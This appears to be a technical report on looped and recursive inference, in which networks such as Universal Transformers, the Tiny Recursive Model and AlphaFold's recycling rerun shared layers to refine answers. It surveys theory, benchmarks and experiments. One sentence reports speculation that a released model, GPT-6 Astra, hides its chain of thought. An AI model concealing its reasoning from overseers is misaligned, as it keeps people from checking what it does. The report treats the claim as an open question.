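# Looped and recursive inference: models that feed their own intermediate results back in to refine an answer

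## What is fed back, and what one loop does

In looped inference, a neural network applies the same group of layers several times to one input, each time starting from what the previous pass produced. The network may feed back a draft answer, such as a partly correct Sudoku grid or a rough protein structure, or internal numbers that it has not yet turned into an answer. Researchers have built such networks for images, protein structures, logic puzzles and language. *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the language side of the field, uses "looped transformer" and "recurrent-depth transformer" interchangeably, while people who build small puzzle solvers usually say "recursive".

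### Layers, parameters and a single pass

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that training sets and that stay fixed afterwards. The formula is divided into stages called layers. Each layer takes in lists of numbers (vectors), multiplies and adds them using its own parameters, applies a simple nonlinear function, and outputs new vectors. The vectors passed from one layer to the next are called the hidden state. One run from input to output is called a forward pass.

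In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the input is a sequence of tokens, which can be pieces of words or cells of a puzzle grid, and the hidden state holds one vector per token. In each layer, self-attention moves information between these vectors, so the vector for one Sudoku cell can include information about the other cells in its row. A small feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. An ordinary transformer with 36 layers has 36 different sets of parameters and uses each once, in order.

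The number of successive steps is therefore the same for every input. A longer input requires more arithmetic in each layer but goes through the same number of layers, and a hard Sudoku gets the same 36 layers as an easy one. Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Transformers*, attribute this constant depth to the fixed stack of layers. If a method needs forty steps, each depending on the one before, a network that uses one layer per step can complete only 36 of them. A network may be able to do several steps in one layer, and there are formal results on when that is possible.

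### The general form

A looped transformer makes the number of steps a setting:

```
h_0     = P(x)
h_{r+1} = F(h_r, x)        for r = 0, 1, ..., R-1
y       = G(h_R)
```

Here `x` is the problem, and the input layers `P` turn it into a first hidden state. The recurrent core `F` is the group of layers that repeats. It runs `R` times, and then the output layers `G` turn the last state into the answer `y`. `F` uses the same parameters on every loop, so only the state changes.

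Supplying the problem `x` to `F` at every loop is called input injection. In Le and colleagues' most basic equation, the core receives only `h_r`; a fuller version adds the problem as a separate, permanent input. Without input injection, the state has to carry both the problem and the work done so far, and anything a loop overwrites is lost. Some designs also give the core another signal. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) writes the update as `F(h_t, x, e_t)`, where `e_t` may encode, for instance, the number of the current loop. A core with that signal can behave differently on loop one and loop seven even when the state is the same.

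A looped model executes more layers than it stores. Suppose a model has 2 input layers, a 4-layer core that runs 8 times, and 2 output layers. It stores parameters for 2 + 4 + 2 = 8 layers but executes 2 + 8 × 4 + 2 = 36, which is its effective depth. It is as deep as the ordinary 36-layer transformer above, with less than a quarter of the layer parameters. Running the core 12 times would raise the effective depth to 52 without adding parameters.

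Reusing layers saves storage but not arithmetic, because a layer takes as much computation to run the eighth time as the first. Le and colleagues add that neither the number of layers stored nor the number executed determines the running time by itself, and that two models with identical counts can compute different things. For example, running layers A and B in the order A, B, A, B does not give the same result as A, A, B, B. The number of layers executed can be far larger than the number stored. The Tiny Recursive Model, a puzzle solver introduced in *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025), has only two layers but executes 42 in each round of improvement, for up to 16 rounds and 672 layer executions.

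### A search across five edges

A toy problem shows what one loop can contribute. The task is to decide whether there is a route from A to F in a graph with nine nodes, A to I, and one-way edges A→B, B→C, C→D, D→E, E→F, B→G and H→I.

Let the state record which nodes are marked, where a mark means "reachable from A". At the start, only A is marked. The core applies a single rule: it keeps every mark and also marks any node that has an edge from a marked node. The output layer outputs yes if F is marked.

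| Loops run | Marked nodes | Answer for F |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | A | no |
| 1 | A, B | no |
| 2 | A, B, C, G | no |
| 3 | A, B, C, D, G | no |
| 4 | A, B, C, D, E, G | no |
| 5 | A, B, C, D, E, F, G | yes |
| 6 | A, B, C, D, E, F, G | yes |

Each loop applies the same rule, so one set of parameters is enough. A stack of unshared layers would have to learn the rule separately in five places, and with this method it would still fail on a route of six edges, which the loop can handle by running once more. If training never went beyond five loops, the sixth is depth extrapolation, and whether a trained network still works there has to be tested.

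The core also needs the list of edges on every loop, because the marks alone don't show where to go next. This is a simple example of why input injection is useful.

The sixth loop changes nothing, so the state has reached a fixed point. This matters most for questions whose answer is no. The model would answer "no" about node I from the beginning, but until the marks stop changing, that answer means only that no mark has reached I yet. It is safe to stop when a loop changes nothing, or after eight loops, because no route among nine nodes needs more than eight edges.

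The limit of one edge per loop comes from this rule, not from the problem. If the state were instead a table of which node can reach which, each loop could join pairs of known paths, doubling the distance covered from one edge at the start to two, then four, then eight, so three loops would be enough. Training does not guarantee that a network will learn either rule, or any correct rule.

### Answers, soft predictions and states

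How much a model can gain from its own draft depends a good deal on the form of the answer. The toy example fed the state back into the core. If it had fed back the decoded answer instead, the core would have received the graph and the word "no" after both the first and second loops. A deterministic core returns the same output for the same input, so it would have kept answering "no" on every later loop. A yes-or-no answer can't record partial progress, whereas a Sudoku grid with sixty correct cells helps the model fill in the other twenty-one.

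A model can pass three things from one loop to the next, and an uncertain Sudoku cell shows how they differ. For example, after some loop the model might give the cell a 55% probability of being a 7 and a 45% probability of being a 3.

Feeding back a *decoded answer* rounds each cell's probabilities to a single value. The next loop receives a grid with a 7 in that cell, without the 45% or any other sign of doubt. A person can read such a draft, and a rule checker can spot two 7s in the same row.

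A *soft prediction* preserves the model's uncertainty about each cell. In the usual form, which Le and colleagues write out, the model averages the vectors for the possible tokens, weighting each by its probability. A cell with a 55% chance of being 7 and a 45% chance of being 3 becomes 0.55 times the vector for 7 plus 0.45 times the vector for 3. This average doesn't preserve how the cells depend on each other, such as the fact that a 3 in this cell would force a 7 two cells along.

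The *hidden state* can also hold those links, along with anything else that fits in its vectors, but nobody can read it directly. It also isn't guaranteed to contain a usable answer before the last loop, unless the model is trained to produce one earlier.

In prediction feedback, a model passes on a draft answer, rounded or soft, and in state feedback it passes on its hidden state. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, built a puzzle solver that uses state feedback. It carries two hidden states, one updated often and one rarely. It injects the input again at each frequent update and decodes an answer from the rarely updated state. Wang and colleagues explained the two states by analogy with fast and slow processing in the brain.

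Jolicoeur-Martineau interpreted the slow state more simply, as the current solution in vector form. The Tiny Recursive Model follows this interpretation, keeping a draft `y` and a working state `z`. One cycle updates `z` several times from `x`, `y` and `z`, then updates `y` once from `y` and `z`. The model feeds back both because feeding back only `y` would lose the work that led to the draft, and feeding back only `z` would require `z` to store the draft too.

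This model uses both kinds of feedback, though the difference between them can be small. The draft `y` stays a set of vectors throughout. An output layer can convert it into digits for display, but the next loop receives the unrounded version. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) goes further by merging `y` and `z` into one state. The numbers in that state that change quickly serve as working memory, and the output layer reads only those that change slowly.

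### Looping, writing and calling again

Repetition of some kind is everywhere in current AI systems, and three kinds are easy to confuse.

*Looping over depth* is the kind described so far. The repetition happens inside a forward pass, before any output appears, and doesn't lengthen the token sequence.

*Chain of thought* is intermediate reasoning that a language model writes out as text. The model produces one token per forward pass, appends it to the input and runs again, so 500 tokens of reasoning take 500 passes. Each pass can use internal vectors stored for earlier tokens, but only the chosen token is fed from the top of the network back to the bottom. Some methods append a hidden vector instead of a token. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026) does not count these methods as looping either, because they extend the sequence, while looping stays on the depth axis.

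In *an agent*, the loop runs outside the model. A program calls a trained model, does something with the output (for example, runs the code the model wrote) and calls the model again with the result. This works with any model and needs no shared layers or special training. The program feeds back text, an image or a file.

The three levels of looping nest inside one another. If an agent makes 20 calls to a looped language model, with 500 tokens written per call and 8 loops per token, the model runs 10,000 forward passes and its recurrent core runs 80,000 times. Public discussion tends to confuse the levels. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, there was talk that the model loops its layers and that it hides its chain of thought. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, treats it as an open question whether the two are related.

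This report covers looping over depth, including models in which a draft answer is part of what is fed back. One example is a puzzle solver trained to feed its last grid back into the same layers. Pasting a chatbot's last grid into a new prompt doesn't count, even if the grid is the same, because only the puzzle solver was trained with the repetition as part of its network.

### Two ancestors, and why sharing is not enough

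Other neural networks repeated a shared computation before transformers did. *Loop the Loopies!* names two forerunners from 2016: the Neural GPU, which applied one learned operation repeatedly to learn algorithms, and Adaptive Computation Time, which lets a recurrent network learn how many updates to make.

Dehghani and colleagues brought the idea to transformers in 2018. Their Universal Transformer replaces the usual stack of layers with a single layer, made of self-attention followed by a transition function, and applies it repeatedly with the same parameters. Each step adds a signal for the step number and revises the vectors for all positions in parallel, whereas older recurrent networks processed a sentence word by word. The design was partly motivated by ordinary transformers' failure on simple tasks, such as copying strings longer than any in training.

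On bAbI, a set of 20 question-answering tasks about very short stories, the ordinary transformer averaged 22.1% error and failed 12 tasks, while the Universal Transformer averaged 0.47% and failed none. Both were trained jointly on all the tasks, using the larger of two training sets. Dehghani and colleagues reported that the ordinary transformer overfitted at every size they tried, so some of the gain may come from having fewer parameters rather than from the repetition.

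They also offered an optional mechanism that let each position stop early. Many successors left it out, according to *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (Sapunov, 2026). The basic design, a single block repeated for an adjustable number of steps, has lasted better. *Universal Reasoning Model* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) returned to it for puzzles.

*ALBERT* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2019) shares layers for a different reason, to fit a language model into less memory. It gives all the layers of BERT, Google's text-understanding model, one common set of parameters. At 24 layers, BERT has 334 million parameters and the corresponding ALBERT has 18 million, though part of that saving comes from a smaller table of word vectors. A comparison that isolates the sharing used a 12-layer model with the small table. Sharing all the layers reduced the parameters from 89 million to 12 million and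 the average score over five language tests from 81.6 to 80.1. Nearly all the loss came from sharing the feed-forward parts. Sharing only the attention parts caused no loss, with an average score of 81.7.

ALBERT is a looped transformer by Le and colleagues' definition. In the equation above, it has a one-layer core with `R` set to 12 or 24, and every input goes through all `R` applications. Training uses only the output after the last application, so it doesn't directly train the state after the tenth to be usable by the output layer, or the state after the twenty-fourth to be a good starting point for a twenty-fifth. Lan and colleagues also measured how far each application moves the state. The movement went up and down and had not stopped after 24 layers, so there was no sign that the model was settling on an answer that further loops would leave unchanged.

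Weight sharing thus lets the program run with a different number of loops. The answers will be good only if training has prepared the core for that number, and fitting the number to the input requires a way to decide when to stop. That decision doesn't depend on weight sharing. Le and colleagues cite PABEE, an early-exit rule from 2020 that works with several kinds of network, including ALBERT. A stack of unshared layers can also stop early, but it cannot continue past its last layer. A looped model that learns small corrections for each loop has a milder form of this problem, because after training with eight loops it has no corrections for a ninth.

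### Four sets of puzzles

Much of the evidence about small looped models comes from four test sets in which both the problem and the answer are grids, so a draft can be partly correct and improve gradually.

Wang and colleagues assembled **Sudoku-Extreme**, a set of 9×9 Sudokus with 1,000 puzzles for training and 422,786 for testing. An answer counts only if the whole grid is right. A strong conventional solver has to guess and backtrack an average of 22 times per puzzle, compared with 0.45 times on Sudoku-Bench, a recent handmade collection.

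**Maze-Hard**, also from Wang and colleagues, has 1,000 training and 1,000 test mazes of 30×30 cells, and the model must mark the shortest path through each one. They kept only mazes whose shortest path is longer than 110 steps. Glass and colleagues point out that a maze can have several equally short paths, and that the stored answers follow one particular rule for breaking ties.

François Chollet published **ARC-AGI-1** in 2019 to test reasoning on unfamiliar problems. Each task typically shows two to five pairs of coloured grids, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. Nearly every task has its own rule, and the usual scoring allows two attempts. Papers on small looped models generally report results on the 400 public evaluation tasks.

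**ARC-AGI-2.** The 2025 successor to ARC-AGI-1 keeps the format but makes the rules harder. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes tasks that combine several interacting rules, and others in which each step can start only after the previous one has finished. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, provides 1,000 training tasks and three evaluation sets of 120 tasks each, one of them public. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that people average about 30 seconds on an ARC-AGI-1 task and about 5 minutes on an ARC-AGI-2 task, although Chollet and colleagues had measured 2.7 minutes for the latter.

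Scores on the two ARC sets often appear beside those of large language models, but the foundation believes that leading language models have been trained, deliberately or not, on a great many ARC-like tasks. In one of the foundation's tests, Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's standard colour numbering in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the numbering nor the benchmark.

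## Why some problems need repeated computation

Two Sudoku puzzles can take the same total work but differ in how much of it has to happen in order. In an easy puzzle, the printed digits settle many blanks directly, so several people could fill in different blanks at the same time. In a hard one, each blank depends on other blanks, so extra people would mostly wait. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce serial problems. The serial depth of a problem is the length of its longest chain of steps in which each step depends on the result of the one before. Widening a network is like adding people to the puzzle, because each layer gets more done but the chain still has to fit into the available layers. Looping allows a longer chain by running layers again on their own output.

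### What a fixed number of layers can do

Complexity theorists study this limit with circuits built from AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. A majority gate outputs 1 if most of its inputs are 1. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on its longest path from input to output. The class TC0 contains the problems these circuits can solve with the same constant depth for every input length and a number of gates that grows only polynomially with that length. In TC1, the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length, so doubling the input adds only a constant amount of depth. Higher classes allow higher powers of the logarithm, and TC is the union of all these classes.

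Liu and colleagues collect earlier proofs that ordinary transformers are in TC0 if their depth and numerical precision stay fixed and their width grows at most polynomially. Such a transformer cannot solve a problem outside TC0 correctly at every input length, whatever its parameters. Liu and colleagues use the term "inherently serial" only for problems outside all of TC. One of their examples is Rule 110, in which eight simple rules turn one row of black and white cells into the next. Rule 110 can imitate any computer, so a general shortcut to its thousandth row would also be a shortcut for computation in general. They list repeated layers and chain of thought among the methods that can solve such problems.

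Nobody has proved that any problem solvable in polynomial time lies outside TC, although most theorists believe that many do. Complexity classes also describe the worst case, and Liu and colleagues accept that a parallel method may solve most instances that arise in practice, or get close enough to the answer. Finally, the classes describe what happens as inputs grow without bound, so they can't be used to determine whether 36 layers are enough for a 9×9 Sudoku, whose size is fixed.

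### One instruction per loop

Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023), in *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, showed that a transformer can run computer programs when nothing limits how many times it loops. They chose its parameters by hand so that each loop executes one instruction. The input sequence holds the program, a memory and a scratchpad, which stores intermediate values and a program counter that points to the next instruction.

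The computer has only one instruction, SUBLEQ, which takes two memory cells, `a` and `b`, and a line number, `c`. It subtracts the value in `a` from the value in `b` and stores the result in `b`. If the result is zero or less, the program jumps to line `c`; otherwise it goes on to the next line. With 3 in `a` and 5 in `b`, the first execution leaves 2 in `b` and moves on. A second execution leaves −1 and jumps. Programmers can build any computation from this instruction, given enough memory.

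Giannou and colleagues needed nine layers and two attention heads. Some layers copy the instruction and the two values to the scratchpad, others subtract and write the result back, and the last ones update the counter. The same nine layers can run a program of any length because each executed instruction takes one loop. Executing 100 instructions therefore takes 100 loops, or 900 layer executions. With 13 layers, similar constructions invert matrices or train a small neural network inside the forward pass.

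The computer's memory is bounded because it has to fit into the input sequence, and the hidden state has to widen slowly as the sequence gets longer. The attention also has to put almost all its weight on the right memory cell. Giannou and colleagues warn against reading the result as a description of real language models, because the way they set the parameters has nothing in common with training.

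### Fewer loops than steps

A transformer can update thousands of positions in parallel, so executing one instruction per loop is a slow way to use it. Some chains of steps that look serial become much shorter when a network combines steps.

Suppose someone shuffles five cups 1,024 times and you have to say where each cup ends up. Following the shuffles one by one takes 1,024 steps. But any two consecutive shuffles can be combined into one, and all the pairs can be combined at the same time, leaving 512 shuffles, then 256, and so on, so ten rounds are enough. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that a looped transformer can use this method to recognize every regular language, meaning every pattern that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can check while reading one symbol at a time. Their transformer runs an eight-layer block once for each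 doubling of the input length, then runs nine final layers. An input of 1,024 symbols therefore takes 10 loops and 89 layer executions in total.

They also proved a result about finding routes through a graph. Their construction uses the faster method from the toy problem, which keeps a table of which nodes can reach which. For each pair of nodes `i` and `j`, a loop checks whether the table already contains a path from `i` to some middle node `k` and one from `k` to `j`. Each loop doubles the longest path covered, so a graph with 128 nodes takes seven loops. The transformer has 17 input layers, a two-layer core that repeats and one output layer, for a total of 17 + 14 + 1 = 32 layer executions.

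An ordinary 32-layer transformer could do the same computation, and Merrill and Sabharwal conclude that fixed depth limits transformers less than the complexity classes suggest when inputs are limited in size. By their formula, 80 layers would be enough for graphs of about 2.1 billion nodes. But memory would run out long before depth did, because the construction needs a blank token for every combination of `i`, `k` and `j`. That comes to about 2.1 million tokens for 128 nodes and about 10^28 for the larger graph.

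Both proofs assume an idealised attention, which splits its weight evenly between the highest-scoring positions and ignores the rest, and numbers whose precision grows with the input length. Under these assumptions, one set of parameters works at every length. If standard conjectures hold, no transformer of fixed depth can solve graph connectivity or recognise the harder regular languages at every length, even with polynomial width. Adding a chain of thought whose length grows only logarithmically doesn't help, because such a transformer can still solve only problems in TC0. Logarithmically many loops are probably too few for some other problems, such as working out the output of an arbitrary logic circuit, where nobody knows how to merge the steps.

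Merrill and Sabharwal tested the prediction by training unlooped transformers on a version of the shuffling task with sequences of up to 1,024 shuffles. They recorded how far into the sequence the best training run stayed at least 95% accurate. In their fit, each doubling of that length took 4.8 more layers, while each doubling of the width added only about seven shuffles. The experiment is good evidence that adding layers helps more than adding width on this task, but it doesn't test looping, because every layer had its own parameters.

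### Replacing written steps with loops

Chain of thought also adds serial steps, one per written token. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) proved that for any transformer that writes `m` tokens of reasoning, some looped transformer reaches the same output in `m` loops without writing those tokens.

The looped version gets the original input followed by `m` blank tokens. It keeps a counter that determines which position each loop may change. On the first loop, the core computes the token that the original model would have written first and stores it as a vector for the next position to use. On the second loop, it computes the next token from the input and the first token. Later loops continue this way, filling the blank positions with the reasoning that the original model would have written out. The proof assumes a fixed input length and an original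 model that always picks its most probable token.

Besides `m` loops, this construction uses `m` extra token positions, a wider hidden state, a few more layers in the core and more attention heads, so, as Le and colleagues point out, the result does not come from depth alone. Extra positions alone would not be enough either. Le and colleagues cite a proof by Merrill and Sabharwal that a fixed-depth transformer stays in TC0 with any polynomial number of blank tokens, while blank tokens and logarithmically many loops together give exactly TC1.

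The theorem doesn't guarantee fewer serial steps, since 500 tokens of reasoning become 500 loops through a core at least as deep as the original model. Saunshi and colleagues expect loops to need fewer serial steps on some problems, because one loop can update every position while a written step adds only one token. They prove this for a task called p-hop induction.

### Looped and unlooped networks on the same tasks

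In p-hop induction, the model receives a string of letters and starts from the last one. One hop goes back to the most recent earlier occurrence of the current letter and then moves one place to the right. After `p` hops, the letter at the current position is the answer. Take this string and `p` = 3:

```
position  1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9  10
letter    a  d  c  b  d  c  a  b  c  a
```

The last letter is the `a` at position 10. The most recent earlier `a` is at position 7, so the first hop lands on position 8, a `b`. The previous `b` is at position 4, so the second hop lands on position 5, a `d`. The previous `d` is at position 2, so the third hop lands on position 3, a `c`, which is the answer.

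Each hop depends on the one before, but a network can also follow this chain in fewer rounds than there are hops. In the first round, it can compute where the hop from each position leads. In the next, it can combine each hop with the one that follows it to get two-hop jumps, and another round can combine those into four-hop jumps. Saunshi and colleagues proved that a single layer is enough for `p` hops if it runs about log2 `p` + 2 times, so seven loops are enough for 32 hops.

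They trained small transformers on this task and two others. In one, the model adds up to 32 three-digit numbers without writing intermediate sums. The other, i-GSM, is a set of artificial school-maths problems in which each quantity depends on others and all arithmetic is modulo 7. For each task, they compared a block of `k` layers looped `L` times with a stack of `k` × `L` distinct layers and with the same `k` layers run once. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

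| Task | Block and loops | k × L distinct layers | k layers once | k layers looped L times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adding 32 numbers | 1 layer × 12 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 99.6 |
| Adding 32 numbers | 2 layers × 6 | 100.0 | 38.8 | 99.5 |
| Adding 32 numbers | 3 layers × 4 | 100.0 | 60.7 | 96.6 |
| 32-hop induction | 1 layer × 6 | 99.6 | 49.0 | 99.5 |
| 32-hop induction | 2 layers × 3 | 99.6 | 59.4 | 99.8 |
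| 32-hop induction | 3 layers × 2 | 99.6 | 73.0 | 99.5 |
| i-GSM | 1 layer × 8 | 73.2 | 24.5 | 73.2 |
| i-GSM | 2 layers × 4 | 73.2 | 54.0 | 73.6 |
| i-GSM | 4 layers × 2 | 73.2 | 71.3 | 71.6 |

On addition, a single layer run 12 times performs almost as well as 12 distinct layers while using a twelfth of the layer parameters, but the same layer run once fails completely. The looped layer also scored 99.9% on sums of 24 numbers, although no training example had 24 numbers. On 32-hop induction, where guessing would score 25%, one layer trained with six loops is nearly perfect, even though the proof requires seven.

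The i-GSM results are less clear-cut. A single layer's accuracy rises from 24.5% with one loop to 52.3% with two, 69.9% with four and 73.2% with eight, with little gain after four loops. Four distinct layers reach 71.3% and eight reach 73.2%. Something other than depth probably keeps these models from solving the remaining quarter of the problems.

On these tasks, sharing parameters reduced accuracy very little at equal depth, whereas it did hurt performance in the language models that Saunshi and colleagues trained on 250 billion tokens. The addition scores come from the best of three training runs, which is appropriate for testing what a network can express but gives little information about how reliably training succeeds. Each model ran for the same number of loops in training and testing, so these scores do not measure the effect of giving a trained model extra loops.

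### Longer chains and more loops

Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*. Their task resembles completing the sentence "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where a model has to recall that John Lennon performed the song and then that his spouse was Yoko Ono. The facts are not in the input, so the model has to memorise them during training and then chain them without writing out intermediate steps. Kohli and colleagues used invented entities and relations, and a question with `k` relations takes `k` hops. Their core has four layers and no input injection.

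In the first experiment, reusing the same layers helped even without extra depth. Some facts appeared in training only on their own, not in two-hop questions. A four-layer core run twice eventually learned to combine these facts in new questions, but an ordinary eight-layer transformer never did, however long it trained. The ordinary model looks up the first fact in its early layers and the second in its later layers, and training gives it no reason to store a fact in the later layers if it has never needed that fact as a second step. The looped model runs the same layers on both passes, so every fact stored in them is available for either step.

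In the second experiment, Kohli and colleagues trained several models on chains of up to 12 hops and tested them on chains of up to 24. With additional loops at test time, the model trained at six loops reached 14 hops and the model trained at eight loops reached 19.

Two things change in such a test, the length of the problem and the number of loops, and the results differ depending on which one changes:

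- **A longer chain at the training loop count.** All the models did badly when the chains got longer and the number of loops stayed the same. Whatever the eight-loop model had learned, eight loops of it were not enough for 19 hops.
- **A familiar chain at a new loop count.** The correct answer's lead over the strongest wrong one grows at first and then shrinks as the loops continue, even on chains as short as those in training.
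- **A longer chain with more loops.** This is where the eight-loop model got from 12 hops to 19. Still longer chains start from a smaller lead, and additional loops eventually stop helping.

A model trained with a random number of loops between two and eight also reached 19 hops from the same data. Kohli and colleagues then trained each model on progressively longer chains until it could no longer master them. The model with a fixed eight loops learned chains of up to 16 hops, and reached 24 with extra loops at test time. The model with random loop counts handled longer chains than this both in training and with extra loops at test time. Ordinary transformers with 8, 16 and 24 layers did better with more layers, but they learned shorter chains than looped models of the same effective depth, and none could handle chains longer than those in training.

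The gains from extra loops also depend on how training starts. In the main experiments, Kohli and colleagues set some parameters to zero so that each loop initially left the hidden state unchanged. They also trained the five-loop model from the usual random starting values, using five random seeds. One run got no benefit from extra loops, one benefited and stayed accurate, and three benefited to varying degrees but then got worse as the loops continued.

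### What training finds

In an earlier version of the experiment, the models seemed to do much better. Trained on chains of up to 40 hops, with as few as four loops, they answered 80-hop questions. Kohli and colleagues then replaced parts of the hidden state with values from an unrelated question and found that only the last few relations in the question had much effect on the answer. In that dataset, those relations nearly determined the answer wherever the chain started, and the models had learned this shortcut instead of following the hops. To remove the shortcut, the researchers redesigned the data for the main experiments so that following the same relation from two different entities always leads to two different entities.

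A construction proves that suitable parameters exist, but training may find other parameters that also give correct answers on the training data. Le and colleagues discuss two proofs that training leads to an iterative algorithm, one for a form of linear regression and one for finding the main direction of variation in a dataset. Both proofs use a simplified kind of attention and make specific assumptions about the data, and neither extends directly to ordinary transformers.

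In *Can You Train a Computer?*, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of Giannou's co-authors, describes attempts to learn through training the SUBLEQ computer that his group had built by hand. One of his students trained a transformer on pairs of memory states before and after one instruction, but gave up after a couple of weeks. Years later, Papailiopoulos returned to the problem with AI coding agents, whose first attempts also failed. The attempt that eventually worked used a smaller machine with 32 memory cells, each holding a number between −128 and 127, and a six-layer transformer with 4.9 million parameters.

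An instruction changes only two of the 33 positions in the sequence, so a network that copies its input is already about 94% correct. To counter this, the training gave the changed positions 100 times the weight of the others. The network trained only on single instructions, but when looped it ran whole programs, including multiplication, division and square roots, and got more than 99.5% of about 800 test runs right. The longest correct run took 61 steps.

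Every training example in that experiment contained the correct state after one instruction, so the network never had to learn which intermediate steps to compute. Most tasks come with only a problem and its answer. Kohli and colleagues' models had to learn from final answers alone. The researchers made this possible by starting with short chains and adding a hop each time the model learned the current length. The model with random loop counts needed more than 1.3 million training updates before it could handle four hops. After that, most further hops took only a few thousand updates each.

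## Feeding predictions back in image and structure tasks

*Human Pose Estimation with Iterative Error Feedback* (Carreira, Fragkiadaki and colleagues, 2015) describes one of the most literal cases of prediction feedback. Its network locates a person's joints in a photograph, and its draft is a set of points that anyone can compare with the picture. Training a network to improve drafts requires examples of drafts, but most datasets contain only problems and finished answers, so the researchers constructed the drafts themselves.

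### Moving the joints of a figure

The network receives its current guess as a drawing. For each of 16 joints, plus a point marking which person to look at, the program draws a soft blob on an otherwise blank image. It stacks these 17 images with the photograph's three colour channels, and the network outputs a shift for each joint:

```
shift_t    = f(photo, drawing of pose_t)
pose_{t+1} = pose_t + shift_t
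```

The model starts from the same pose for every person, the median pose in the training set. It receives the photograph again on every pass, so the loop has input injection.

In training, the correct shift for a joint points straight at its true position and is at most 20 pixels long, so a wrist that starts 50 pixels away should move 20 pixels, then 20, then 10. The training drafts all lie on these straight lines, and each shift counts as a separate training example. At test time, the network works from its own drafts, which don't follow the lines exactly. To prepare it for this, Carreira and colleagues trained it on the first shift alone for a while, then on the first two, and so on. When they trained it on all the shifts from the start, for the same total time, accuracy was almost ten percentage points lower and the joints drifted over repeated passes.

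They compared the method with two alternatives on MPII, a standard collection of photographs of people. The table gives the percentage of joints placed within half a head's length of the correct position.

| Method | Passes | Head | Wrist | Ankle | Whole body |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predict the pose once | 1 | 92.9 | 61.7 | 53.3 | 74.8 |
| Predict the whole pose again on each pass | 3 | 91.9 | 59.9 | 51.8 | 73.4 |
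| Predict a limited shift on each pass | 3 | 95.2 | 71.5 | 66.4 | 81.0 |

The middle row is a control that uses as many passes as the last row. It scores slightly worse than a single pass, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain. Carreira and colleagues think limited shifts are easier to learn because the right direction stays the same from pass to pass. The gain is 13 points for ankles but about two for heads, which a single pass already finds. A fourth pass made little difference.

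### Recycling a protein structure

AlphaFold 2, a model from the AI company DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence and similar sequences in other organisms. In each pass, the input goes through 48 blocks that revise the network's representation of each pair of amino acids, and a final module then places the atoms in space. The outputs go back into the same network for the next pass, so four passes make 192 block executions. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, call this outer loop "recycling" and relate it to earlier methods in computer vision.

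Jumper and colleagues froze the network and trained a separate output module for each block to follow the draft structure as it changed. For LmrP, a protein of 408 amino acids, the network predicted the right shape for each of the two main parts within the first few layers. For ORF8, a coronavirus protein of 106 amino acids, the draft went through several arrangements and needed almost the full depth. In this pair at least, the harder protein needed more steps even though it was much smaller.

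Jumper and colleagues say that recycling contributes "markedly" to accuracy. Later work tested more than the usual three recycles, or four passes through the network. *ColabFold* describes a widely accessible version of AlphaFold 2 that recycles three times by default, and reports that 12 recycles helped on proteins with few known relatives. In *Petascale Homology Search for Structure Prediction*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023) used 62 protein domains from the harder categories of CASP15, the 2022 round of a blind prediction contest. They first searched a vast public archive of genetic data for additional related sequences, which raised the average score from 65.80 to 70.97 on a scale from 0 to 100. Increasing the number of recycles from three to 12 then raised the score to 75.54, almost as large a gain as the search produced.

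The gain from recycling depends heavily on the target. *Evaluation of AlphaFold antibody–antigen modeling with implications for improving predictive accuracy* covers 426 complexes in which an antibody binds to its target. About half of the predictions that reached at least medium accuracy after three recycles had been incorrect before the first. But *Structural Modeling of Nanobodies* reports no significant difference from using ten recycles on nanobodies, small antibody fragments. Two of the three binding loops improved slightly and the third got slightly worse. Recycling probably helps complexes more because the first prediction can fit the two molecules together wrongly, which leaves a large error to correct. The overall shape of a nanobody barely changed with more recycling.

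These experiments show that extra passes help a network already built to recycle. They don't compare it with an unlooped network of 192 distinct blocks, which would have needed far more storage and might have been harder to train.

### From small mazes to large ones

Schwarzschild and colleagues (2021) and Bansal and colleagues (2022) used loops to test whether networks had learned a procedure that also worked on larger problems. They trained convolutional networks on small problems, then tested them on larger ones with more loops. Their "deep thinking" networks solved mazes, chess puzzles and prefix sums, which are running totals along a string of bits. A convolutional layer combines information only from neighbouring positions, so information needs more layer executions to cross a larger maze.

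Running more loops can also make the answer worse, which Bansal and colleagues called overthinking. To prevent it, they added input injection, which they called "recall", and progressive training. Progressive training teaches the network to make progress from states reached after varying numbers of loops, so that it doesn't learn a fixed routine for each loop. Kohli and colleagues' random loop counts, described earlier, serve a similar purpose.

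Shu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LoopViT*, credit this work with showing that looped networks might generalise as algorithms do, but object that its convolutional designs suited only narrow tasks. More recent maze solvers mostly use transformers. In *Selection, Reflection and Self-Refinement* (2025), Deng, Sun and colleagues describe one that uses recall for only part of the run. Its first loops receive the puzzle each time:

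```
z_{t+1} = f(z_t, x)     first stage
z_{t+1} = f(z_t, 0)     second stage
```

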